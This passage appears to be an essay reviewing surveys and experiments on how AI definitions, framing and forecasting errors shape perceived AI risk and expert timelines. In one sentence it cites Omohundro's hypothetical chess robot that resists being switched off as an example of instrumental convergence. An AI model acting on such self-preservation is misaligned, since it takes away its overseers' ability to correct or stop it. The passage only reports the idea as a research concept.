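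In one version, Corion is autonomous and can turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In the contrasting version, it stays off until somebody needs it. Other participants read either that Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze or that it felt nothing. Corion has the same job in every version, so its work can't explain any difference in how threatening it seems.

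Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, reading about an autonomous Corion raised the average rating by about half a point. Autonomy also raised perceived harm in the two larger experiments that varied autonomy and sentience together. Sentience raised it by about half a point when Pauketat and colleagues tested it alone, but made no detectable difference in the two that varied both.

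These effects are small, even though the manipulation was strong. The description of an autonomous Corion moved people's ratings of its autonomy from about 12 to 75 out of 100. Yet in the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm. One likely reason is that the statements were about robots and AIs in general, and a reader can find Corion alarming without changing their mind about other machines. All the participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which may have made them sympathize with it.

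In his reply to Norbert Wiener, Arthur Samuel assured the readers of *Science* that a machine has no will of its own. That is close to denying that it is autonomous, and autonomy is the property that consistently made AI seem more harmful in these experiments. His argument could therefore have calmed people who accepted it, though probably not by much.

Perceiving more harm did not automatically lead people to demand precautions. Describing an AI as autonomous never increased support for banning advanced AI. Describing it as sentient increased support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the largest. People who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans more, but changing the description of one machine was evidently not enough to change what people wanted governments to do.

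### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The best evidence that wording affects experts' answers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked the researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and defined "everything" in two ways.

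Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to answer about one of two milestones. For 1,714 researchers, it was high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For 774, it was full automation of labor, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it.

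Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. (Reports often call this the median date, but it is the midpoint of a combined forecast, and the typical researcher may have given a different year.) The result was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Two earlier surveys had found similar gaps:

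| Survey | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This gap is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. Chance decided who got which question, so the gap can't be due to optimists answering one and sceptics the other. The difference between the questions must have caused nearly all of it.

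But the questions also differed in ways other than their definitions. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than thinking of "tasks" does. In the paper's October 2025 version, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

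Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as a framing effect, but they describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions about as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a long wait between the two would be unsurprising. The gap is puzzling only under the definition that the researchers saw.

The form of a question can change forecast dates substantially even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group forecast a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group within 34.

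AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* suggests combining the two definitions and giving a range. The combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is better than quoting a single date chosen to suit the speaker's argument. A minister who reads "2047" may think the next few governments will have to deal with the matter, while one who reads "2116" may think nobody now alive will. The experiment shows that a choice between two reasonable definitions can produce that difference even when nobody is trying to play down a risk.

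### Do later dates mean less worry?

For the delay claim, it also matters whether people who expect general AI later think it less dangerous. Grace and colleagues didn't test this, but they asked random groups differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, 10 percent for the probability that human inability to control AI would, and 5 percent for the probability that AI advances would do so within 100 years.

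AI Impacts' *FAQ* presents this agreement as a sign that the result is robust, and it is robust compared with a gap of 69 years. The numbers don't quite fit together, though, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Grace and colleagues also mention a more worrying result from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

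Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the 2023 survey, a normal rate for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but the opinions of those who answered may still have differed from the opinions of those who didn't.

AI Impacts, the project behind these surveys, has since published a newer one, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

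The Forecasting Research Institute tried to define AGI much more precisely for a panel questioned in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it by 2050.

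Even this question depended on how experts define AGI, because the panelists had to predict when more than half of them would *agree* that it existed. A forecast of 2050 is therefore a guess about both machines and other experts' opinions. It is also easy to misquote, because the date assumes that AGI will come at all. If there is an 80 percent chance that AGI ever comes, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent.

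Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress may have shifted more than these dates suggest. In 2023, about 35 percent told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them more optimistic for humanity, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how many researchers changed their minds.

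### What worries researchers most

Another survey seems to contradict these findings. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand and put only 3.4 percent under existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent under malicious use, 9.9 percent under misuse and 8.8 percent under misinformation. Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction.

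That conclusion is right, but it is compatible with the results from Grace and colleagues. A person can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. Asking for a single greatest worry also hides the others. When Grace and colleagues asked about each scenario separately, 86 percent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools.

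The comparison also depends on how the answers were categorized. Karanam counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 percent. If no answer fell under both headings, the two would total 7.4 percent, slightly more than the 7.1 percent who mentioned jobs.

Some answers are direct evidence of people using a boundary to discount a risk. One researcher wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," which is the reply the delay claim predicts. But only 1.4 percent of answers, from roughly 50 people, expressed no concern at all, and most of those people may have had other reasons. Another researcher was not worried about a superintelligent machine going rogue, but was worried about people using "way more 'stupid' AI" to benefit themselves at others' expense. Emily Bender likewise dismissed one danger and found another in the machine's stupidity.

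Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and came closer to linking such views with judged risk. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, and the two groups differed on how important AI safety is. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Steve Omohundro's chess robot that resists being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

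This could mean that people dismiss the risk because they don't know the arguments, or that people who find the risk silly don't bother to read about it. Grace and colleagues similarly found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give it higher probabilities, and the direction of cause is unclear there too. Field's sample is also small, and 78 percent of it agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so unfamiliarity with the jargon evidently didn't prevent concern.

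In a survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58 percent of researchers in the survey gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Many experts seem to think the public worries for the wrong reasons while also finding the danger hard to rule out.

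### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three preregistered online experiments had 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Immediate harms also worried people much more than catastrophe did.

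This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. The UCL results are also evidence against it, since researchers were still worried mainly about misuse and misinformation after years of headlines about extinction. But critics are usually also concerned that extinction warnings take parliaments' limited time and foundations' limited money away from work on bias. These experiments couldn't test that, because people answering an online survey don't have to give up either.

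### Getting fixed targets wrong

People can also be slow to recognise a risk because they underestimate the pace of progress. Researchers can separate this from the effect of definitions by looking at forecasts about a fixed target, such as the score on a particular test by a particular date.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on his panel. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On a programming test he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, and the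 general public were both further off than AI experts. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, language models also did significantly better on three established tests than participants had expected, and that superforecasters had again underestimated the models most.

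Todd gives two main reasons for his own mistakes, and neither has to do with what counts as real intelligence. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. Someone who has seen a score rise from 2 to 4 percent may expect the same amount of progress to take it from 10 to 12, when it is more likely to take it from 10 to 20.

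The evidence from the last 18 months shows how large an error people can make without changing a definition, but forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Researchers in the later AI Impacts surveys also expected 15 of 18 milestones from the 2016 survey to take longer than their predecessors had.

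Asking about a specific task also doesn't remove every influence of older definitions of intelligence. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights".

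That is a milder version of the belief that machines only recombine what people have put into them. It made one forecast much too low, though Todd wasn't trying to raise the bar or belittle AI. The White House council's 2016 "chasm" between narrow and general AI had worked in the same way. Forecasting error could therefore explain most of these numbers without the delay claim, but in mathematics the two explanations overlap.

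### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changed only the definition of intelligence and then measured how dangerous people thought AI was. Santoro and Monin measured where people drew a boundary, but not how risky they thought AI was. Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived harm, but they varied how much the machine could do on its own, which is a real property of the machine and a sensible thing to worry about. Grace and colleagues changed the definition, but they measured predicted dates rather than perceived danger.

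The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. All participants would read the same list of things an AI system can and can't do. One group would also be told that experts class the system as narrow AI, another that they class it as AGI, and a third would get no label. Participants would then rate how likely the system was to cause serious harm and say what its developer should have to do before releasing it. If the "narrow" label led people to rate harm as less likely and require less of the developer, a definition would have made them discount a risk while the facts stayed the same. Officials and AI researchers would be better participants than the general public, because the delay claim is mostly about them.

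The 2023 survey might already contain a rough version of this experiment. Researchers were randomly assigned to consider either tasks or occupations, and the occupations group gave much later dates. If that group also gave lower probabilities of extinction, then a definition that puts general AI further off makes it seem safer.

Delay happens over years, so no single questionnaire can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to this because it repeats some questions to the same people. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered, and over those nine months they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. If the institute also regularly asked them whether AGI exists yet and which precautions they support, it could find out which answer changes first.
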